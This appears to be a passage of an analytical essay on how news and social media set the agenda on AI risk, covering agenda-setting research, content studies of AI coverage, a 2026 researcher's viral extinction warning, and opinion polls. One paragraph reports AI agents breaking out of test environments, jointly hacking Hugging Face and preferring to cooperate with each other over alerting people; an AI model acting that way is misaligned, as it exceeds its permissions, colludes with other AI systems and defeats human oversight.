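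One way to investigate whether media attention leads or follows public attention is to see which changes first. A *Granger test* checks whether past values of one series, such as the daily number of news stories, improve predictions of another, such as the number of tweets. *Road to the White House* (2020) applied the test to US presidential primaries and found that news and Twitter each helped to predict the other, with news the stronger predictor. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) found the opposite tendency in attention to foreign countries. Of 37,056 pairs of countries, public attention helped to predict media attention in 5,817, and media attention helped to predict public attention in 2,594. In at least three quarters of the pairs, neither predicted the other.

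Even a clear result would not answer the original objection. If reporters hear of an event at noon and the public reacts in the evening, news coverage will predict public attention even if the public would have heard about the event anyway.

An experiment can rule this out, because researchers decide when the stories appear. In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets. Groups of these outlets published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, people wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts than expected about those broad policy areas. That is about 63 per cent of one ordinary day's posts, or 9 per cent a day if spread evenly over the week.

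This is the best evidence here that news coverage can lead public discussion, because randomly chosen dates are unrelated to events. It shows that articles make people talk about an issue, but not that people then rank it above their other worries. In Sweden, Shehata and Strömbäck found that people came to see an issue as more important after traditional news media had covered it more. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites their result as a reason to count articles about AI.

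### A limited number of places

McCombs and Shaw mention that a newspaper prints only about 15 per cent of the material it has on a given day. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) built a theory around this kind of shortage of space. They call the places where people discuss social problems *public arenas*. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can hold at once. Problems and the people who promote them compete for this space, and a problem that lacks fresh drama tends to lose its place even if it is getting worse.

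The arenas also affect each other. For example, a legislative hearing on AI gives newspapers a story, and the story gives legislators a reason to hold another hearing. According to a summary quoted in *Celebrity status*, the competition produces a hierarchy: a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Machine takeover spent decades on the margins, where the mailing lists and small institutes kept it alive.

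The theory explains why an issue can disappear without anyone solving or refuting it. Automation lost attention in the late 1960s partly because attention shifted to inflation. But the theory doesn't explain which problem wins attention unless someone can measure how dramatic each problem is before they compete, rather than infer it from the result.

### Downs's five stages

The American economist Anthony Downs had earlier described what happens to a single issue over time. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length, he argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages:

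1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events bring the problem to everyone's attention, and people are confident that society can soon solve it.
3. *Realising the cost.* People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because the problem comes from something that benefits many of them.
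4. *Gradual decline.* Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue reaches the second stage.
5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but more than it did before its discovery, because programmes and institutions set up at the peak survive.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. Those likely to do so harm a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, and result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are.

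Downs based all this on observing the environmental movement, without measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested part of it by listing 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards than before. This supports Downs's claim about the last stage, at least for government bodies. Newspapers may behave similarly, since a paper that appoints an AI correspondent when public interest peaks will keep getting AI stories from that correspondent afterwards.

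### AI news and the cycle

The first years after ChatGPT match the early stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle reasonably well. Specialists had been worried for decades, a product that anyone could try appeared in November 2022, and by the following spring researchers and executives were signing public warnings. It was also soon obvious that a remedy would require sacrifices. A pause in AI development would take something away from the people who use AI and from the companies and investors who profit from it, much as cleaner air required sacrifices from drivers in Downs's example.

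Technological unemployment is close to the kind of problem he had in mind, and he included unemployment in his list. Even in a bad year most people keep their jobs, which helps explain why interest in the subject can collapse while a minority is still suffering.

Machine takeover fits less well. It hasn't happened, so no minority is suffering from it, and if it did happen it would affect everyone. It is also exciting in itself, which should help keep it in the news. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, whereas AI systems have become much more capable since 2022. Finally, the euphoria he described was confidence that society could solve the problem, while much of the enthusiasm after ChatGPT was for the product that was causing the worry.

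The decline in public interest is the hardest part of Downs's cycle to check. AI still made alarming headlines in February 2026, with Matt Shumer's essay, and in September 2026, with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. These could be the occasional revivals of the fifth stage, or signs that interest never faded. Yearly counts of AI stories up to the end of 2026 could help settle this, but the large content studies stop in the autumn of 2024. Downs also set no limit on how long each stage lasts, so a long run of heavy coverage can't refute him.

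*AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) similarly argues that theories of stages and of public arenas mainly describe a short burst of coverage and explain little about issues that stay in the news. Nisbet (2006) studied 25 years of coverage of a scientific controversy and looked for the causes of the waves of coverage rather than their typical order. The causes included lobbying, competition from other issues, journalists' need for a story with a plot, and which kind of journalist gets the assignment. A political reporter and a technology reporter may write very different articles about the same AI system.

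### Thirty years of the New York Times

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) explain in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the field gradually expanded from studying which issues the news covers to studying which features of an issue it makes prominent, which brought it closer to the study of framing. The longest record of this kind for AI covers a single newspaper, the New York Times. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million of its articles from 1986 to mid-2016. (Eric Horvitz had organised the 2009 meeting at Asilomar.) They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to read each one and mark its attitude and any specific hopes or fears.

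Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Worries about AI's effect on work also rose sharply in the last few years, while hopes that AI would improve work became less common.

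Despite the tripling, Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in three decades. They counted a fear as present if just one of the three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, 81 per cent of the labels were correct. Requiring two readers to agree made every label correct but missed 41 per cent of the relevant paragraphs. False labels inflate the totals, but they wouldn't create a rising trend unless readers made them more often in recent articles.

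Fast and Horvitz treated the New York Times as a stand-in for public opinion, which is risky because editors choose what to print. They found a similar rise in talk of losing control of AI among comments on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. But Reddit users don't represent the general public either, and some presumably read the New York Times, so its coverage may have influenced their comments.

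Most other early studies also found that news coverage of AI was positive. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) summarises three of them, by Chuan and colleagues (2019), Sun and colleagues (2020) and Ouchchy and colleagues (2020). The articles in these studies dealt far more with productivity and efficiency than with ethics or regulation. When ethical questions came up, journalists tended to present them as practical rather than moral. Two of the studies used fewer than 1,000 articles each, so they are weak evidence about any rare subject, but their findings on general tone match those of Fast and Horvitz.

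AI coverage then grew more negative, according to a study by Ryazanov and colleagues (2024) of how ChatGPT had changed it. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared 12 countries and found that North American coverage was more negative than coverage elsewhere.

### Which dangers get the space

A negative article about AI may concern fake photographs or biased hiring rather than takeover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, therefore counted the dangers separately. They collected 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using the AI model GPT-4o, they identified one or more negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and sorted the effects into categories.

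| Danger | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Among all 42,853 AI articles from the two years after ChatGPT's release, including those that reported no harm, about 10 per cent mentioned economic harm. Only about 3 per cent mentioned existential risk, meaning extinction or loss of control.

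These shares are rough. GPT-4o often chose a different category from the human readers who checked it, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The researchers reported only the broad categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had identified. They also could not open about three quarters of the articles they wanted, many of which were behind paywalls. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, a difference that McCombs and Shaw recorded.

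Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for those on the left. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at politics, covers six countries and uses a different list of dangers. GPT-4o matched human readers much better in this study, with a score of 0.90.

Among American outlets, those on the right covered social, economic and environmental harm least, in 25.7 per cent of their articles. Outlets just right of centre covered it most, in 40.2 per cent, so attention to lost jobs and inequality doesn't simply decline from left to right. Outlets on the right most often covered deliberate misuse of AI, in 43.1 per cent of articles, which for them included governments making AI "woke". Misuse appeared in 36.2 per cent of articles from outlets on the left, which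 worried that AI would spread far-right propaganda.

The two sides also wrote differently about unsafe AI systems. Outlets on the left described chatbots with crude safeguards that users could easily break, while those on the right wrote more about AI that might wipe out humanity or escape human control. This comparison is based on examples the researchers selected, not a count, and outlets on the right supplied under 6 per cent of the American articles.

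Earlier British studies differ on whether coverage of AI divides along political lines. Brennen (2018) found that right-leaning outlets stressed automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins (2023) found no strong political division in headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

Stories in a single category, such as "existential risk", can still frame AI in different ways. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) drew on millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and on interviews with AI professionals. It identified three debates in the coverage: how developers make AI, whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. The debate about tools and minds matters most for fears of takeover, because a reader who thinks of AI as a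 tool can easily imagine it replacing a typist but will find it hard to imagine it seizing power.

### Is North American news afraid of AI?

Piper and Pearman offer another explanation for the darker tone in North America, which is that its newspapers are negative about most things. They studied 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations, four from North America and the rest from China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to 9 September 2024. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that contained the search terms but were mainly about something else.

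Two AI models summarised the moral of each story in one sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "fairness" counted as cautionary, and words such as "progress", "growth" and "opportunity" counted as innovative. In a sample of 100 articles, human readers judged 96 per cent of one model's keywords and 82 per cent of the other's to be at least moderately relevant.

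North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman accounted for whether the models had also rated each article as positive, neutral or negative.

To see how such an adjustment works, suppose that half of one region's articles are negative, but only a fifth of another's are. In both regions, 80 per cent of the negative articles and 40 per cent of the others have a cautionary moral. Cautionary morals then appear in 60 per cent of the first region's articles and 48 per cent of the second's. The 12-point gap disappears if researchers compare negative articles only with negative ones, and the rest with the rest. In the real data, about a third of the gap remained, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn.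 The remaining difference was with China and India. After the adjustment, Middle Eastern articles were about as cautionary as North American ones.

The adjustment shows less than it seems to. The models were instructed to assess how each article represented AI, not how gloomy the newspaper was in general. An article that presents AI as harmful will usually have a cautionary moral, so the adjustment removes part of the difference it was supposed to explain.

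The comparison articles are better evidence of a general habit of negativity. The models rated 40.8 per cent of them as negative in North America, against 14.9 to 24.5 per cent in the other regions. For articles about AI, the figures were 33.1 per cent and 12.8 to 14.7 per cent. North American newspapers were therefore more negative than the others about both AI and other subjects, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. However, the published instructions contain only the question about AI. If the models answered it for articles that barely mentioned AI, it is unclear what the ratings measured.

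China Daily and the South China Morning Post represent China in the study, but both are published in English and may not resemble what most Chinese people read. The results don't measure fear of takeover or unemployment, because a cautionary moral can also concern privacy or copyright. The articles also predate the warnings of 2025 and 2026, including Dario Amodei's forecast about office jobs.

### Film robots in the news

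Critics often complain that journalists illustrate AI stories with pictures of the Terminator. The content studies can't show how common this is, because the researchers analysed only text. Film references do appear in the text of some articles, such as the mention of *Transcendence* in the 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and his colleagues.

The best evidence on written references comes from Fast and Horvitz, who looked at the keywords that the New York Times attaches to its articles. "Science fiction" was linked to AI throughout the thirty years they studied, most strongly in the early 1990s. The link weakened as AI articles became associated with chess, search engines and driverless vehicles. "Doomsday" was a typical keyword from 2010 to 2015, so talk of catastrophe became more prominent after the link with science fiction had peaked.

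Keywords are a crude guide, however, because they describe an article's subject. They would pick out a review of a robot film but could miss a report that compares a laboratory's machine to HAL. Fast and Horvitz's readers went through the actual paragraphs and found that AI's role in fiction had become a more common topic over time.

Researchers sometimes also borrow the imagery. Cools and colleagues (2024) describe American newspapers as moving between a "helping hand" frame and a "Frankenstein" frame, though an article can use the Frankenstein frame without mentioning Mary Shelley's novel. When Fast and Horvitz defined the fear of losing control of AI, they gave as examples the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*.

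## Why one warning spreads when earlier ones did not

On social media, a warning can reach millions of people before any editor decides whether to print it. Between May 2024 and September 2026, three researchers resigned from leading AI companies and explained why on the social network X. The third post appears to have had more than 25 times as many views as either of the first two.

### Three resignations

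Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the first stage of training new models, left Anthropic after a few months and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".

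| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | 9 February 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | Over 150 million in two days, 169 million in five |
| Reposts | No figure | About 5,000 in two days | 164,000 |
| Main complaint | Products came before safety | Several connected crises, including AI | Companies are racing to build something that could kill everyone |

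The view counts for Leike and Sharma come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). No independent source confirms Leike's count of 6 million. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives the same number, but this blog post cites Fortune, which published Lichtenberg's article, for another detail and may have taken the number from there. Sharma's count was taken early. *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* (Particle.news) cites Forbes for about 1 million views on the day of the post, and *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* mentions a thread with 15 million viewers in which Sharma posted a joke a few days later. Even if Sharma's letter had reached all 15 million, Coxon's post would still have had 11 times as many views.

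PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) put Coxon's view count at more than 70 million on 9 September. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) put it at over 150 million the next afternoon, and paddo put it at 169 million on 13 September. Almost nine tenths of those 169 million views therefore came in the first two days.

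Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that the posts reached 100 million people overnight. That figure almost certainly counts views, and one person can account for several. X had about 125 million daily mobile users in January, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), so 100 million different people would be equal to four-fifths of that number.

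Coxon's warning was much easier to repeat than Leike's or Sharma's because Coxon said who might die and roughly when. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line Lichtenberg quotes is about a company's priorities and doesn't mention anyone dying. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called Sharma's letter cryptic.

### The week of Coxon's post

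The Wall Street Journal interviewed Coxon before the thread appeared. In the article, republished by To Vima (2026), Coxon said that colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to paddo, sceptics found that the article came out 18 minutes before the thread and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. This timing suggests that Coxon planned the launch, as most people do with announcements, but that planning doesn't explain what other employees then wrote.

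In the third of seven posts, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes later that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger also estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. By 10 September the reply had 40.2 million views and the post it quoted had 24.1 million, according to the copies in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

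Coxon's main claim was about what people in the laboratories believed, and these colleagues were good witnesses to that. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true. It also didn't cover everything in the post, since Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, which end about six years later. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger's clarification that the risk from present models was low and that the worry was superintelligence. A summary above The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) overstated Hubinger's message by attributing the 10 per cent figure to Anthropic, although Hubinger had written "I personally think".

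By Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton had told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. Bernie Sanders also responded, but he was already working on a bill to pause AI development before Coxon posted. On 13 September, too late to explain the post's reach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Amodei wanted to slow AI development without halting it, whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving the models might be necessary.

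Forlini objected that Coxon had issued the warning without offering documents, naming a dangerous project or giving the public anything to do. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called this "vagueposting" and expected it to lead to bad policy. Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised anyone could reach such a definite conclusion after six weeks in a job. Coxon told Axios it had been four months. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim of extinction itself "absolutely preposterous".

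Others again suspected marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had long voiced this suspicion. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* revealed that Coxon had resigned two months before he was due to receive any Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, but the thread attacked OpenAI too. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, though telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to attract them.

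### Thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how crowds form. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before he or she joins in. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to sign a petition, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to sign. Those two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

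If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the protest ends with one signature because nobody is willing to sign second. The two groups' average thresholds are almost the same, 49.5 and 49.51, but an outsider who saw only the results would think one group was furious and the other content.

The model can also show the effect of a more receptive public. Suppose some event makes everyone in the second group need one fewer companion, so the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98. One person signs, two more follow, then another two, until all 100 have signed. If any one person except the first were removed, everyone else would still sign. In the model, a more receptive public therefore makes a cascade depend less on luck, though luck still matters.

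The model fits the laboratories' staff better than it fits the public. An employee who agreed with Coxon might have stayed quiet until a colleague spoke. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the episode a *preference cascade*, in which people reveal what they already privately believed. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI posted about three hours after Hubinger and quoted Hubinger's reply. Anna Wang of Anthropic posted about 16 hours after Coxon and called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". But Wang quoted Coxon, not Hubinger, and might have spoken up without Hubinger's example.

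Many employees' thresholds for speaking out were probably low already. In July, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg gives 1,100 signatories, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, gives 1,300. They included Coxon, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An Anthropic employee who expressed alarm in September took less risk than one who did so in 2024, because the company's chief executive had already asked for a way to slow down.

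However, nobody can observe the thresholds, so anyone can invent a set that fits what happened. This makes the model more useful for showing why similar warnings can have different results than for predicting which one will spread.

### Copying and repetition

Most people who read the thread had no inside knowledge of AI, so they had to judge the thread partly by other people's reactions. In an *information cascade*, people sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them. Suppose people decide one after another whether a claim is true. Each person has a private clue that is right two times in three, and can see what everyone before them decided but not the clues those people had.

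1. The first person follows the clue, and so does the second.
2. If both accept the claim, a third person whose clue is against it faces two clues in favour and one against, and accepts it too.
3. The third person's decision now says nothing about the third clue, so the fourth person is in the same position and also accepts.
4. If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

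The chance that two people in a row both have misleading clues is 1/9, and the chance that both have accurate ones is 4/9. If their clues conflict, the process starts again with the next two people, so one chain in five settles on the wrong answer. Thousands of people can therefore reach an agreement based on only two clues. If 100 people instead voted without watching each other, the majority would almost never be wrong.

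The confirmations from AI companies have a similar weakness. Zeteo listed nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had given warnings within 72 hours. But colleagues read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so their warnings aren't nine independent pieces of evidence.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a related process called an *availability cascade*. A claim seems more plausible the more people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it. Lichtenberg points out that such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to trust Coxon's warning more or less than Sharma's.

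Repetition doesn't always have this effect. After decades of films about robot uprisings, most of the students in Budapest were still not convinced that one was likely. The students could dismiss a film as fiction, but readers could not dismiss a warning from the head of alignment at an AI company that way.

### What had changed by September 2026

Lichtenberg argues that the warning spread mainly because the public was already angry with AI companies, above all about data centres. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, few people had an opinion on data centres. Polls showed a majority of Americans turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent thought rapid construction was a bad idea and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.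 The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict new data centres over the summer. Many people also feared for their jobs.

Someone who resents a higher power bill may be more willing to believe that the companies are reckless, even though the bill is no particular reason to expect human extinction. In terms of Robert Shiller's epidemic model, the anger may have made more people receptive to the warning. But the anger doesn't explain the timing well, because Sharma resigned in February, when residents were already stopping projects, and the letter had far fewer views in its first two days.

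The second change was that AI systems had done something alarming. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their testing environments and into real computer systems. In one attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers told KLCC (2026), a public radio station, that they were struck by how the agents seemed more inclined to work with each other than to alert a person. Both companies paused some tests.

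Coxon's thread predicted systems that could "hack anything", and readers who had followed the news knew of recent examples. These break-ins were far less serious than extinction, but they may have alarmed people, as Roger Kasperson and his colleagues would expect, because they seemed to show that nobody was in control.

Anger and incidents were probably not enough by themselves to make Coxon's warning spread, because two earlier warnings did not start a comparable wave of news. The July letter came after OpenAI's models had escaped, and its more than a thousand signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry. On 6 September, two days before Coxon's thread, Pachocki wrote that "no one is prepared for the consequences" of machine intelligence continuing to rise so fast. He was far more senior than Coxon, and his readers had seen the same electricity bills and reports of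 hacking. Coxon wrote about dying, while both earlier warnings used careful language about pacing and caution.

Amrith Ramkumar, who wrote the Wall Street Journal article, told PBS that the warning spread partly because Coxon was leaving the industry and had nothing to gain. That can't be the main difference, because Sharma had also left, to study poetry.

paddo credits the replies. In paddo's account, earlier resignations met with silence from the companies' staff, whereas this time senior colleagues agreed in public and gave a number. Axios also judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive", and Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. The 40 million views of Hubinger's reply show that the confirmation was news in itself. But popular posts attract replies, so the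 confirmation may have been partly a result of the attention. Hubinger answered a thread that the Wall Street Journal and several policy accounts had already publicised.

Coxon, Leike and Sharma all posted on X. Many of the people who build AI and report on it use the site, so an argument between colleagues can quickly become a national story. The site's ranking software, which determines what each user sees, may have favoured Coxon's thread over theirs. *Rabble-rousers in the new king’s court* compared ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter before it became X, and found that ranking concentrated attention on fewer accounts and favoured provocative posts. The software may have changed since.

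The repost counts are also weak evidence that reposting alone did not drive the views. Sharma's letter had one repost for every 200 views, and Coxon's first post had about one for every 1,000. If reposting alone had driven the views, Coxon's post should have had the higher rate. Ranking, news coverage and links from other sites may have brought in much of the audience. The comparison is rough, because enthusiasts usually see a post first and the proportion of readers who repost it falls as it reaches everyone else.

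Of these explanations, the combination of plain wording and support from senior colleagues best fits the contrast with the July letter and with Pachocki. The anger and the incidents probably made that combination more powerful than it would have been in 2024. Three resignations are far too few to establish this explanation, and under the threshold model a trivial difference could have been enough to make one warning spread when the others did not.

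### Do experts still matter more than incidents?

In their study of tweets, Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman credited experts with spreading the fear at a time when AI had not yet caused a disaster. By September 2026 there had been real incidents, though no catastrophe, and the order of events suggests that experts still played a large part. The break-ins became public in the summer, but attention peaked weeks later, when a researcher said what such systems might lead to. Most people also learned of the break-ins from the companies whose models had carried them out.

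The two causes are now harder to separate. The July letter followed the first break-ins, and Marks cited the hacking when supporting Coxon. Incidents may therefore frighten experts, who then frighten everyone else. Researchers who counted tweets could attribute all of that fear to the experts, because it is their posts that people share. To measure the incidents' own effect, researchers would need to know how much people worried in the weeks between the first announcements and Coxon's thread.

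### Telling luck from readiness

X could settle part of the question with its records. If Coxon's first post was already gaining millions of views an hour before Hubinger replied, the reply did not start the surge. If the growth was slowing and then jumped, paddo's explanation becomes much stronger. The records would also show how many views came from followers, the ranking software and links on other sites.

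Researchers would also need to count the warnings that failed to spread. Comparing three famous resignations leaves out everyone who quit, posted a similar message and got a few thousand views. If the public had become more receptive, warnings of this kind should have reached larger audiences on average during 2026, including those from obscure employees. If Coxon was lucky, audiences for most other warnings would not have grown. Posts from the days after 8 September can't be used for this test, because they benefited from the attention Coxon had drawn.

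Researchers could go further with an experiment that divides volunteers into a dozen separate networks and puts the same messages into each, including some like Leike's, Sharma's and Coxon's, with the names and companies changed. In half of the networks, a senior colleague would confirm the most alarming message. If the same message spread the most in every network, its content and the volunteers' existing worries would explain its success. If different messages spread the most, chance would have to explain much of their success. Researchers could repeat the experiment every few months with new volunteers to see whether people were becoming easier to alarm. It is too late to measure how receptive people were before Coxon's post.

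## What the public believes and how much it cares

Pollsters had asked Americans about AI and human extinction for years before Jacob Coxon's post, but they seldom used the same wording twice. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable figures on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. Pollsters need to repeat a question exactly to show that opinion has changed, because a small change in wording can shift the results more than a year of news does.

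### One question over three years

The polling company YouGov regularly asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,099 in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026), changing only "AI" to "artificial intelligence (AI)" in the question. YouGov (2025) gives two results from between those polls, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives one from late 2024.

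| Dates of the interviews | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |

The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 5.4 points (the square root of 3.8² + 3.8²). The rise from 37 to 43 per cent is barely large enough to rule out chance, and the rise from 43 to 45 could easily be chance. Between the last two polls, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book, campaigners collected signatures for a ban on superintelligence, and Matt Shumer's essay got 80 million views. But the national figure hardly moved, and Americans in the spring of 2026 were about as worried as in November 2023.

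Concern about AI ending humanity rose much more among liberals than in the country as a whole. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent. If liberals were a quarter of all adults and nobody else changed their minds, the 19-point rise among liberals would add only about 5 points to the national figure.

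Party politics may explain part of this. President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction, which could make liberals more suspicious of the technology and conservatives less so. Before Coxon's post, Democrats and Republicans had already swapped places on whether they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans did, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 per cent, while overall confidence had barely changed. The timing fits the political explanation but doesn't prove it, because AI also changed a great deal in those two years.

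Using AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about human extinction. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Yet in June 2025, 51 per cent of weekly users expected AI to be good for society and 27 per cent expected it to be bad. Many people who like AI apparently also find it alarming, or at least say they do when a pollster asks.

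### Polls after Coxon's warning

Three polls on AI came out in the weeks after 8 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which appeared by 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

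Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The university said the poll followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Politico interviews certainly took place after Coxon's post, and the interviews for the other two polls very probably did.

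The 73 per cent from September can't be compared with YouGov's 45 per cent from April to measure the warning's effect, because the questions are too different. Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked a question about daily life in the same words before and after 8 September. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, before Coxon's post, and was 53 per cent in September 2026, after it.

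This comparison doesn't show that the warning had no effect, because people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of daily life. Even a repeated question about extinction could not isolate the warning's effect, because by the time Public First began its interviews, Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed the call.

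A survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) would be a good basis for a before-and-after test. The center recruits its panel by random sampling, unlike YouGov, whose panel members volunteer. It put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third round would show whether opinion after September differed from opinion in the summer.

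### The same fear in different words

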